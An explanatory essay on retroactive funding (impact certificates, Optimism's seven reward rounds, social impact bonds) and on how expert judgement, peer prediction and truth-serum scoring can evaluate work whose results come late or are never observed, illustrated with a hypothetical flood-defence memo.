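*Retroactive funding* means paying for work after its value has become visible. For example, a donor could promise in 2026 to reward good flood plans in 2046. If people trust the promise, investors can cover the costs now in return for a share of the reward, so the donor helps to fund work today without spending anything yet. Unlike an employer who defers pay, the donor doesn't have to choose anyone in advance. The donor also pays nothing for projects that fail.

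### What a promise is worth today

Suppose a project costs $100,000 and has a 20% chance of earning a $1 million reward in five years. The expected reward is $200,000. Investors who require a 15% annual return will advance 200,000/1.15⁵, or about $99,000, which almost covers the cost. If they think there is only a 50% chance that the payer will keep the promise, they will advance about $50,000, and the project probably won't happen. They would also advance about $50,000 if they trusted the payer completely but had to wait ten years. With a twenty-year wait, they would advance about $12,000, and the reward would have to be $8.2 million for them to cover the whole cost.

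The arrangement is expensive for the payer too. At a discount rate of 5%, a $1 million reward in five years costs $784,000 today. If the payer's own staff could find equally promising projects, ordinary grants of $100,000 would produce one success for every $500,000 spent. Grants would cost more per success only if fewer than about 13% of the staff's choices succeeded. So the case for retroactive funding depends on investors choosing projects much better than the payer's staff, or on the payer saving a lot of work.

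In a reply to *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Denis Drescher, who helped to build an impact market, argues that a funder who pays after the fact and expects one project in ten to succeed would have only a tenth as many to examine. He also expects investors to know people and opportunities that a central funder never hears about. His argument seems plausible for small projects, where examining an application can cost nearly as much as the grant.

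### Prizes, bonds and certificates

Nobel prizes can come decades after the work they reward when proof is slow to arrive. Peter Higgs and François Englert published their theories of how particles acquire mass in 1964 and received the physics prize in 2013, a year after experimenters found the predicted particle. Robert Brout, Englert's co-author, had died by then, and the rules don't allow posthumous awards. In *The Nobel Prize delay* (2014), Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues found that the wait between discovery and prize had grown significantly. According to Science Codex's *Nobel prize candidates wait often over 20 years to win their prize*, about 11% of physics prizes before 1940 came more than twenty years after the discovery. By 1985 the figure was 60%, and the shares for chemistry and medicine had also risen.

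The delay may have causes other than growing caution among committees. Yian Yin, a computational social scientist, suggested to Scientific American that there may now be more breakthroughs than prizes, and that people sometimes recognise a discovery's importance only decades later. Whatever the cause, the prize can't finance research. An investor who requires 15% a year would value a guaranteed $1 million in thirty years at about $15,000 today, and a young physicist's chance of a Nobel prize at even less.

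*Social impact bonds* avoid much of the uncertainty by fixing the terms in advance. Investors pay for a social programme, and a government repays them with a return if the programme meets an agreed target. In the first, which began in 2010, investors put up about £5 million to help men leaving Peterborough prison in England after short sentences. Evaluators compared the men's reconvictions in the year after release with those of similar men from other prisons and found 9% fewer, which beat the target of 7.5%. In 2017 the investors got their money back with a return of about 3% a year. In New York, Goldman Sachs lent $7.2 million for a programme for teenagers in the Rikers Island jail. The programme did not reduce reoffending, so the city paid nothing, but Michael Bloomberg's foundation had guaranteed $6 million of the loan.

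These contracts work where the result comes soon and evaluators can find a comparison group. The Peterborough contract paid investors based on a one-year proxy, so they did not have to wait to see how the men's lives turned out.

*Impact certificates* leave the terms open. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* starts with the simplest arrangement, in which a charitable funder announces that it may later pay for good things it likes. This is easy to set up, but nobody gets money to start, so by itself it mostly encourages people to do cheap things they might have done anyway. With certificates, a project raises money upfront by selling investors a document that represents its good effects, and the funder buys the document later if the effects were real.

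Investors can resell certificates, so nobody has to hold one for twenty years. An investor in a flood plan could sell in 2031, after a good levee inspection. But each new owner wants a return for the years of waiting, so resale doesn't lower the cost of the wait. Resale also gives the first investor a reason to care about what buyers will believe in 2031, which may differ from what the city finds out in 2046.

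### Seven rounds at Optimism

Optimism, a blockchain network that processes transactions for the larger Ethereum network, ran the largest experiment. It set aside 859 million of its OP tokens, a fifth of the total supply, to reward work that had already helped the network, much of it free software. Its motto was "impact = profit", meaning people should gain as much from the network as they contribute. The figures below come mostly from LamprosDAO's *RetroPGF/RF Evolution & Numbers*.

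| Round | Reward | Voters | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2021) | $1 million | 24 | Quadratic voting on projects |
| 2 (2023) | 10 million OP | 74 | Mean of voters' allocations |
| 3 (2023) | 30 million OP | 146 | Median allocation, with at least 17 votes |
| 4 (2024) | 10 million OP | 133 | Votes on how to weight metrics |
| 5 (2024) | 8 million OP | 111 | Ballots on projects within a category |
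| 6 (2024) | 2.4 million OP | 178 | Ballots on projects, with randomly chosen guest voters |
| 7 (2025) | Up to 16 million OP | Members and guests | Votes on scoring algorithms |

In quadratic voting, a project's score from each voter is the square root of the tokens that voter gives it. A voter who gives 100 tokens to one project adds 10 to its score, while splitting them equally among four projects adds 5 to each, or 20 in all. The rule therefore favours broad support over a few enthusiasts. BanklessDAO's *The hOPe Series* reports that in each of the first two rounds, projects voters classed as "high impact" got little more than those they classed as "moderate impact".

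The third round overwhelmed its voters. *RetroPGF 3* (Cuesta Cañada, 2024), Optimism's own review, reports that 1,594 applied and reviewers excluded 967, many for spam. Voters still faced 643 applications. According to Optimism's *Retro Citizen Rewards*, they spent more than 30 hours each on average, which would allow less than three minutes per application for anyone who read them all. Projects with fewer than 17 votes got nothing, so applicants lobbied voters by private message, and one participant compared the round to a popularity contest. A recipient in the top 1% got about 300,000 OP and the median recipient about 45,000, a narrow range if a few projects matter far more than the rest.

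Cuesta Cañada also complains that the 20% of projects that brought in the most transaction fees received only 5% of the rewards. This is a failure only if fees measure a project's value. Most of the top recipients maintained software that all of Ethereum relies on, which may earn Optimism no fees of its own.

Voters also had reasons to misstate their views. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) shows that none of the rules in the first four rounds was *strategyproof*, because under each of them a voter could sometimes gain by exaggerating. Suppose one voter thinks project A deserves 75% of the money and another thinks it deserves none. Under the mean rule it gets 37.5%. If the first voter claims that A deserves everything, it gets 50%, which is closer to the 75% that voter wants. Briman and colleagues recommend a rule based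 on medians that removes this incentive when there are more than two projects. In their simulations it resisted manipulation better, but came no closer than some of the old rules to the "ground truth", which was the set of opinions used to generate the votes. The simulations therefore didn't test whether voters recognise real impact.

For the fourth round, Optimism asked voters to choose weights for 16 metrics instead of judging individual projects, and a formula applied those weights to roughly 200 projects (Cervone, 2024, *A deeper dive on the impact metrics for Optimism Retro Funding 4*). This gave voters a manageable amount to read and left less room for lobbying, but it suited only projects whose use leaves a record on the blockchain. It also gave those projects a reason to chase the metrics.

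The next two rounds rewarded infrastructure and governance, where good metrics are scarcer, and voters went back to judging projects. Open Source Observer, a group that measures the effects of software funding, reports that each voter in the fifth round was randomly assigned a category of 20 to 30 projects, which made the workload manageable. Voters also chose the size of the budget, and 62 of the 111 opted for the maximum of 8 million OP, perhaps because they weren't spending their own money.

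In the sixth round, Open Source Observer received the largest award, 88,000 OP, for its published analyses. In *Opening up the ballot box (RF6 edition)* (2024), the group's co-founder Carl Cervone treats its results as a sign that visibility often counts for more than measurable, lasting impact. By the seventh round, the group was running the algorithms that set the rewards, and voters only chose between algorithms.

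### Judging with hindsight

Optimism's founding idea was that "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful". That is surely true, and a judge in 2046 will know whether the city flooded. But *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* argues that even in hindsight it is hard to measure how much good a project did, trace the good to its cause, and compare projects of different kinds. Retroactive judges, like investors assessing fund managers, see successes that are partly due to luck, and they hear more about some projects than others. They also have to guess what would have happened without the project. For example, without a popular programming library, developers might have used a slightly worse one.

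The same difficulty makes it hard to tell whether the rewards led to more good work. The first round paid for contributions made before any formal reward existed, so it could influence only what people did next. Cervone, in *What's been the impact of Retro Funding so far?*, found that funded projects had more developers after the third round, even compared with crypto projects that had never received such rewards. But voters chose projects they thought were doing well, which might have grown faster anyway. Use of the funded projects also rose, at a time when use of similar networks was rising everywhere. A clearer effect of the incentive is that more than 50 projects made their code public to apply for the fourth round, though Cervone wondered whether the habit would last.

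The effect of ordinary grants for free software is similarly uncertain. Domenech Burin (2026), in *Measuring the Invisible*, calls the causal effect of public funding on such projects unresolved.

### The promise in 2026

In January 2026 Optimism paused the programme for at least twelve months. Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) explains that letting the community allocate money no longer fitted a strategy of selling to businesses. It also announced a coming proposal to use some or all of the roughly 775 million tokens left in the reserve for other purposes. The programme had committed 81.4 million OP, or 9.5% of its allocation, by August, according to Optimism's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026). The update still describes the other 90.5% as preserved for future rewards, but forecasts that none of it will enter circulation before May 2027.

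Optimism paid out rewards seven times and may yet resume them, but anyone who wrote free software in 2025 hoping for a reward in 2026 didn't get one, however valuable the software was. Some builders had already felt let down in 2024, when Optimism moved away from funding public goods. Lefteris Karapetsas, the founder of a portfolio-tracking service, told Optimism's forum that he felt "cheated", Unchained reported. The 50% doubt in the opening example doesn't look excessive for a payer that can change its strategy by announcement. A payer could reduce the doubt by putting the money in a trust with fixed terms, but it would then be stuck with those terms if they turned out badly.

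### Rewards for reckless projects

Retroactive payers usually reward success and charge nothing for harm. Suppose a project costs $40,000 and has a 10% chance of doing $1 million worth of good and a 90% chance of doing $500,000 worth of harm. On average, it does $350,000 more harm than good. But if a payer will give $1 million for the good result, investors can expect $100,000 on average, which is a profit of $60,000, ignoring the wait. They may therefore fund a project that they all expect to do harm, because its certificate is worth nothing whether it fails harmlessly or disastrously. This is the main objection in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*.

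A grant-maker doesn't fine people for harm either, but a grant pays the same whatever happens, so it doesn't make a risky project more attractive than a safe one. The main concern in the post is work where accidents could be terrible, such as dangerous experiments in virology or machine learning.

Drescher replies that prize contests have long had the same flaw without regularly causing catastrophes, and that few investors would back a project that the known payers would disapprove of. This is much less reassuring about rare disasters than about essays and software libraries, because even a long record may not include a rare disaster.

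One fix is to cap the reward at the project's expected value when it began. The harmful project would then get nothing. But taken literally, the rule also discourages good gambles. If the project in the opening example had a 20% chance of doing $1 million of good, its expected value was $200,000. If a payer gives only that much after a success, investors can expect just 20% of $200,000, or $40,000, from a project that costs $100,000. It is better to use the original prospects as a pass-or-fail test and pay the full reward to projects that pass. Even then, outcome bias will make a successful gamble look wiser than it was. And since a certificate is worth whatever the most generous future payer will give, one careless payer can undo the others' restraint.

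Another proposal in the forum debate is to require a deposit, which the payer destroys if the project does harm. In the example, a deposit of more than $66,700 removes the investors' expected profit, because they lose it 90% of the time. But honest projects have to pay it too. If the deposit earns no interest for five years, tying up $66,700 costs investors who require a 15% annual return about $33,500, enough to stop a project that could barely raise the money to cover its costs. Somebody must also estimate in advance how much harm each project might do, the kind of prediction retroactive funding was supposed to avoid. Taking the penalty from a person's rewards for other projects ties up less money, but it works only on people who have other rewards.

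Short selling, or betting that a certificate will fall in price, doesn't help. The harmful project's certificate is worth $100,000 to an investor, so anyone who bets against it should expect to lose money.

Compulsory insurance looks better. Every project would have to buy a policy that pays for any harm it turns out to have done, and insurers would assess the risk beforehand to set the price. One commenter gives the example of a project with an even chance of saving one life or killing two people. The premium must cover one expected death, while the expected reward is for half a life saved, so the project doesn't go ahead. However, the policy has to be in place before work starts, and an insurer can't pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets.

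A flood plan needs that protection. Suppose an adviser recommends lower levees, which save the city $20 million but lead to $500 million of damage if the 200-year storm comes. The storm has a 9.5% chance of coming by 2046, and if it doesn't, the plan may win a prize. An insurer who had to cover the damage would charge at least $48 million, more than the plan saves. But to set that price, the insurer would need somebody to read the plan in 2026 and judge how well the levees would hold.

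## Expert judgement of research and policy at completion

Nobody seems to have measured how well engineers can predict the outcome of a twenty-year plan by reading it. But scientists regularly judge one another's proposals and papers, and researchers have compared many of those judgements with what happened later.

A grader who can't see the outcome can grade the reasoning and method instead, which is called *process-based evaluation*. For a flood memo, the grader asks what the plan assumes about soil, storms and sea level, and which assumptions would change the recommendation if they were wrong. The grader also asks whether the adviser seriously considered other plans, how good the evidence is, and whether the memo gives probabilities, such as a 10% chance that the gate will cost twice the estimate, instead of words like "unlikely". A checklist can confirm that the memo contains all this,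 but an expert should also notice flaws in the content, such as soil samples taken from the wrong side of the inlet. *Competence and Quality in Real-Life Decision Making* points out that this approach assumes that good processes lead to good decisions on average and in the long run.

### Grant reviewers and later discoveries

Committees of scientists score applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the scores of 137,215 grants that the NIH funded from 1980 to 2008 with the papers, citations and patents that followed. Among grants that the same committee considered in the same year, a score about 10 points worse was associated with 19.6% fewer citations.

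After Li and Agha adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and institution, the gap between better-scored and worse-scored proposals was still 14.8%. The reviewers had apparently seen something in the proposals themselves, beyond the career records that a checklist could assess. Scores were even better at predicting exceptional papers. A score 10 points worse was associated with 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%.

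In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, the range in which the NIH now has to make most of its choices. When a grant with more citations than the median was compared with one with fewer, the more cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations, and 17% of the grants with a perfect score produced no citations.

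These results are compatible. The average grant in Li and Agha's data led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A difference of 15% is about 43 citations, which is useful when funding thousands of grants but gives almost no help in choosing between two. A city choosing among a few memos is much closer to the second case. Fang and colleagues also mixed fields and years with different citation habits, which probably makes the reviewers look somewhat worse than they were.

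Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers should pick the best fifth of applications and then fund some of them at random. The same reasoning suggests that the city's engineers should put more effort into rejecting bad memos than into ranking the good ones.

### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested its reviewers by giving about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger test in 2021, when the committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed about 35%. In both years, the second committee would have rejected roughly half of the papers that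 the first accepted.

The committees agreed least about the top papers. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

When the organisers later asked the people in charge of the disputed papers why the committees had disagreed, 48% of the answers described the paper as borderline. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. So a second group of readers helps catch errors, even if it does little to settle which of two good papers is better.

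Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, estimated how much of the variation in the 2014 scores came from personal opinion. They treated each score as the sum of the paper's quality as all reviewers see it (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general leniency (0.24), and the reviewer's own view of that paper (1.27). After correcting for leniency, they attributed about half of the remaining variation to personal opinion.

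The true share may be higher. If three independent reviewers score each paper, the two committees' average scores should have a correlation of

1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) ≈ 0.75

but the actual correlation was 0.55 in 2014 and about 0.58 in 2021. Reviewers on the same committee must have agreed for reasons that the other committee didn't share, perhaps because they discussed the papers. Other conferences look similar. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, and found that independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time.

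Graders who agree can still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence note that two committees would agree perfectly but choose badly if both accepted the papers with the most references. They therefore looked up how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, quality scores had no detectable correlation with citations (0.05). Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak (0.22). One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

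They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and poor at identifying good ones. That seems a little strong, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Among accepted papers, the best predictor of citations was the reviewers' confidence in their own reviews (a correlation of 0.25), possibly because reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers. Clear writing probably helps a paper attract citations, but it doesn't affect whether a project such as a levee works.

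### Ideas that look worse at first

Citations are themselves a proxy, and they accumulate especially slowly for unusual work. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, studied papers from 2001 in all scientific fields. They called a paper novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of journals with little in common. Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most-cited 1% in their first three years, but more likely after 15 years. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals than expected. Their citation counts varied more, so novelty is risky and doesn't reliably indicate quality.

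Some papers wait much longer. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched about 22 million papers for work that attracted little attention for years and then a great deal. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year, c₀, to those in its best year, c_m, which comes m years later. They then added up how far the paper fell below that line each year:

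B = Σ [c₀ + (c_m − c₀) × t/m − c_t] / max(1, c_t)

Here c_t is the number of citations in year t, and the sum runs from year 0 to year m. A paper whose citations rise steadily has a B of 0. A paper that nobody cites until its twentieth year, when it gets 100 citations, has a B of 950. One high scorer was the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on the strange behaviour of linked particles, which became heavily cited only in the 1990s. Ke and colleagues found no clear boundary between such papers and ordinary ones.

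These findings make the tests of peer review harder to interpret, because a reviewer who backed an unusual project may look mistaken after seven years but right after thirty. But the findings don't show that ignored work is usually good, since papers that never deserved attention are also ignored and nobody catalogues them.

Reviewers often prefer safer work, as when the NIH's reviewers advised Mario Capecchi to drop the project that later won him a Nobel prize. Graders who have spent their careers building levees might similarly undervalue the flood memo's plan to buy out a district. NeurIPS asked reviewers to judge separately whether a paper might have a major impact. According to Cortes and Lawrence, these judgements predicted citations among accepted papers, but with a correlation of only 0.16, and the two committees' answers correlated at just 0.27.

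### Predicting which findings hold up

Experts are better at judging whether a finding is true. Researchers can check a finding by repeating the study with new participants to see whether the effect appears again. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled forecasts for 103 published findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. Before the new results were known, researchers estimated in a survey how likely each finding was to replicate, then traded contracts that paid out if it did. The final market price served as the group's forecast.

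About half of the findings replicated. The markets called 73% of the results correctly and the surveys 66%. Both were too optimistic, with average forecasts of 63% and 61%. Like the NeurIPS reviewers, the markets were most reliable about weak work: only three of the 31 findings that they expected to fail succeeded, while about a third of those they expected to succeed failed. (Some of the failures may have been bad luck in the new studies.)

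A simple rule based only on the original p-value does about as well. About 74% of the findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or lower replicated, compared with 28% of the others. Predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would have been right 72% to 74% of the time.

Other studies had similar results. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), experienced participants were no more accurate than beginners, within the margin of error. Forecasts based on p-values alone classified 76% of the claims correctly, compared with 69% for a prediction market and 72% for a survey. With only 29 replications, these differences mean little, but they provide no evidence that the traders improved on the p-values. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without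 a doctorate in psychology were right 59% of the time, and 67% when they were told how strong the original evidence was.

Experts are still needed, because they devised the rule and had a stock of replications to check it against. More elaborate automatic methods have also had mixed results. In the last round of a contest that the Center for Open Science held in 2025 and 2026, only 8 of 15 teams scored better than they would have by always answering 50%.

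The largest test of human forecasts covered 3,000 papers, though only 37 replications were available to check them. According to *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, a market and structured group discussion would each rank a finding that replicated above one that failed about 76% of the time. The figure for the NIH scores was 54%. The comparison is rough, because the NIH grants had already passed a strict selection, but it makes sense that experts are better at judging whether a claim is sound than how much will come of it. The city's engineers should likewise be better at spotting a doubtful claim about soil than at predicting how the city will fare by 2046.

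Expert opinion is a weak substitute for a test, even for judging whether a finding is sound. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found that 57% of 28 classic psychology findings replicated, compared with the prediction market's forecast of 70%. They concluded that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting one.

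### Having to answer for the method

People may also work differently when they know how they will be judged. *Process accountability* requires them to justify how they reached a decision, and *outcome accountability* requires them to answer for the result. Psychologists long favoured process accountability. In a 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that having to explain a decision leads to more careful thinking mainly when people know about the requirement before they form an opinion and don't know what their audience wants to hear. Otherwise they tend to say what the audience wants to hear or defend what they have already decided. An adviser who knows that the council wants a gate is therefore likely to write a good justification for building one.

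Outcome accountability can also lead people to take more risks that could benefit themselves at their clients' expense. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* reports that Pitesa and Thau found this effect in simulated investment decisions, where process accountability led people to take fewer such risks.

Most of this evidence comes from short experiments. The meta-analysis *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* found only nine experiments that directly compared outcome and process accountability, all conducted in laboratories, with a total of 1,080 participants.

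Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be held accountable for their accuracy, for how well their written explanations followed a set of forecasting guidelines, or for both. Those held accountable for accuracy forecast better than those held accountable for following the guidelines, by about as much as working in a team improved forecasts. Even so, forecasters who applied more of the guidelines tended to be more accurate. Those held accountable for following the guidelines also wrote explanations that were more useful to other people, and combining the two kinds of accountability kept some of both benefits.

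Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, identify a likely reason for the weaker forecasts. In their experiments, process accountability made people stick to the rules even when the rules didn't fit the case, while outcome accountability made people depart from them too readily. Following a procedure becomes box-ticking when graders can see whether someone completed a step but not whether it helped, and when completing it protects that person from blame. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, worry about this in spy agencies, which face blame for both missed threats and false alarms. They argue that the blame encourages symbolic changes instead of real reform, and recommend measuring the accuracy of the agencies' forecasts.

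The tournament's questions resolved quickly enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes. A flood adviser can't be judged on the outcome that quickly, but the city can ask for the memo to include forecasts that will resolve within a year or two, such as the price of the first building contract or the results of the first soil tests.

### Criteria for the flood memo

The engineers might begin with seven criteria.

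| Criterion | Bad plan it would catch | Bad plan that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| The memo is clear and admits its limitations | Hardly any | Any well-written one |
| It compares at least three plans | One whose author never considered another option | One that appears beside two feeble rivals |
| Its main claims cite evidence | One that rests on guesses | One that rests on carefully selected studies |
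| Its probabilities are explicit and consistent | One that treats the 200-year storm as a 0.5% risk over twenty years | One with sensible probabilities and weak levees |
| The engineers can rerun its flood model and cost estimates | One with faulty calculations | One with correct calculations and false assumptions |
| It beats the strongest rival plan the engineers can think of | One that costs more than an equally safe alternative | One that shares a mistake with its rival |
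| Its most important assumption survives an independent test | One whose levees stand on soil that can't support them | One that fails for a reason nobody thought to test |

Good writing and a few days' work can be enough for a bad plan to satisfy the first four. They are still worth including, because a memo that fails them gives the engineers little to check. The last three are harder to satisfy because the engineers do some of the work themselves and choose what to test.

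Rerunning the calculations takes little work if the adviser hands over the data and software. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes attempts to repeat the analyses in 143 social science papers. Researchers got at least approximately the same results for 91% of papers that shared both data and code, but for only 38% of those whose data they had to reconstruct. Even when a rerun succeeds, a different method may give a different result. When at least five independent analysts studied the data from each of 100 papers in their own way, only 34% of their results closely matched the original, although 74% of their analyses supported the same conclusion. The city might therefore ask a second team to estimate the flood risk without seeing the adviser's method.

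The marks for the seven criteria should not be added up, because failing the soil test should be enough to reject a plan. Suppose each criterion is worth 10 points. A polished plan with levees on soft soil might get 10 for each of the first five, 5 for the comparison with a strong rival, and 0 for the soil test, for a total of 55. A sound but plainly written plan might get 6 for each of the first four and 8 for each of the last three, for a total of 48. Two groups of engineers should read the memo separately, and a serious flaw should count even if only one group finds it.

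The engineers will still miss mistakes that their whole profession makes. If everyone in 2026 underestimates how fast the sea will rise, the adviser, the rival plan and both groups of graders will probably use the same low figure, so the memo will pass.

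## Results that are never observed

The city's engineers may never learn whether they graded the memo well, even if the storm comes. Suppose the city builds the gate and the levees, and a storm in 2040 does $50 million of damage. Without the defences, the same storm might have done $800 million, or only $60 million, so they could have prevented $750 million of damage or $10 million. No one can observe both results, which the statistician Paul Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference.

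### What voters reward

Prevention is hard to reward when its results are never observed, as US elections illustrate. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared county results in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disasters. Relief spending helps people after a disaster, for instance by compensating farmers for lost crops, while preparedness spending pays for things like flood control. Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of a county's vote, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

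Yet preparedness seemed to save much more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on it over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so this reduction saved $49.4 million, while 1% of preparedness spending was $6.7 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 in a single cycle. Including savings in later cycles, and allowing for interest and wear, they estimated a total saving of about $15 per dollar.

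The $15 is an average over projects the government chose to fund, and the best project it rejected would probably save less. The estimate is also imprecise. The standard error of the 0.105 figure alone allows for savings from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar in one cycle.

Healy and Malhotra found that voters don't reward politicians for disaster preparedness. Voters may overlook it because they can't see the damage it prevents, but the study better supports another explanation, that people may prefer money in their own hands. Voters rewarded payments to individuals but not collective relief such as clearing debris, whose benefits are easy to see. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* disputes the finding that voters don't reward preparedness. Both studies could be partly right if voters like preparedness in principle but rarely know which politician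 paid for it.

### Judging a class of decisions

Healy and Malhotra could not observe what any one county would have lost without its flood projects, but they could estimate an average by comparing many counties. Random assignment makes such comparisons more trustworthy. Suppose 400 towns apply for grants to raise their levees, and the government can afford only 200, so it chooses the towns by lottery. Over the next ten years, towns with grants lose an average of $3 million to floods and the others lose $5 million. Because the grants were assigned by chance, we can estimate that they saved about $2 million per town, though differences in weather between the two groups could make that estimate too high or too low.

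That average would be the same whether the grants saved every town $2 million or saved half of them $6 million and cost the other half $2 million by encouraging people to build on low ground. No mayor can prove that the grant helped a particular town. But the average is enough for a government deciding whether to continue the programme, and a city can grade an adviser partly on how well similar recommendations have worked elsewhere.

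To estimate what would have happened if a decision had gone the other way, researchers need many similar decisions, including some that did go the other way for reasons unrelated to the likely results. The places they compare must also not affect one another. For example, a levee can push water onto an unprotected town across the river, which increases that town's losses and makes the levee look more valuable than it is.

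A global treaty on carbon emissions affects every country, so there is no unaffected group to compare with. Other policies guard against events that have never happened. Suppose a policy would cut the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of going forty years without a nuclear war would be 67% without the policy and 82% with it, so forty years without one would be very weak evidence that the policy worked.

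The engineers can compare only parts of the flood memo with past plans. Many cities have raised levees, but few have combined levees, a gate and a buyout on a coast like this one. The more similar the engineers require past plans to be, the fewer they will find. For the parts with no useful precedent, and for questions whose answers no event will ever reveal, they can only compare one person's judgement with another's.

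### Why paying for agreement fails

Paying judges when they agree, the obvious way to use other people's judgements, can punish honesty. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) explain this problem and offer a remedy called *peer prediction*. They intended it for opinions that nobody can check and for outcomes that come too late to motivate the people giving the opinions.

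Their numerical example can be applied to the memo. Suppose half of all memos are good, and a good memo seems sound to 85% of the engineers who read it and a bad one to 45%. An engineer who finds a memo unsound should conclude that it is probably bad. But because many engineers find even bad memos sound, she should still expect a 54% chance that the next engineer will find this one sound. If the city pays her for agreeing with that engineer, she can expect to earn the most by calling the memo sound.

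Under peer prediction, the city instead turns her report into a forecast of what the other engineer will say. If she reports "unsound", the forecast is a 54% chance of "sound" and a 46% chance of "unsound". If she reports "sound", it is 71% and 29%. The city then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, here the logarithm of the probability it gave to the other engineer's actual report. Her expected score is

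0.54 × ln(0.54) + 0.46 × ln(0.46) = −0.69

if she is honest, and

0.54 × ln(0.71) + 0.46 × ln(0.29) = −0.75

if she lies. The city can add a fixed amount to make the payments positive. To produce the forecasts, it needs to know how well one engineer's opinion predicts another's, which it could estimate from past pairs of reviews.

Honesty earns an engineer the best score only if the other engineers are honest too. If they all call every memo sound, each scores ln(0.71), or −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. Nobody gains by being the first to tell the truth, so the city could end up paying more for reviews that contain no information.

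### Answers that are more common than expected

In 2004 the MIT researcher Drazen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum*, which doesn't require the organiser to know how opinions are related. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer that 30% of people give, when the average prediction was 20%, scores ln(1.5), or about 0.41. If the other 70% gave an answer with a predicted share of 80%, they score ln(0.875), or −0.13. A separate score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

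The method uses the fact that people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. An engineer who finds a memo unsound has reason to expect more "unsound" verdicts than colleagues who find it sound would expect. She should therefore expect the average prediction to underestimate how many people give her answer. With the numbers in the previous example and a large group of honest engineers, she can expect a score of about 0.15 for saying "unsound" and −0.19 for saying "sound".

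*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes tests that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise these, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. This is good evidence that the method can discourage bluffing, but people can still honestly report mistaken beliefs.

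Prelec and two colleagues later used the same idea to look for correct answers. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say "yes" and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know the answer is "no" expect to be outnumbered. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one given more often than people predicted, which can be "no" even when most people say "yes". According to MIT News, the method produced 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices.

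All those questions had known answers, and some respondents probably knew something the majority didn't. If a surprisingly large minority of engineers doubts the levees, they may know something about the soil, or they may all have read the same alarming article. The city should treat the result as a reason to investigate.

### Predicting another group of forecasters

*Reciprocal scoring* relies more on choosing good judges. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting forecasters with strong records, dividing them into two separate groups, and paying each forecaster for being close to the other group's median. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to agree on.

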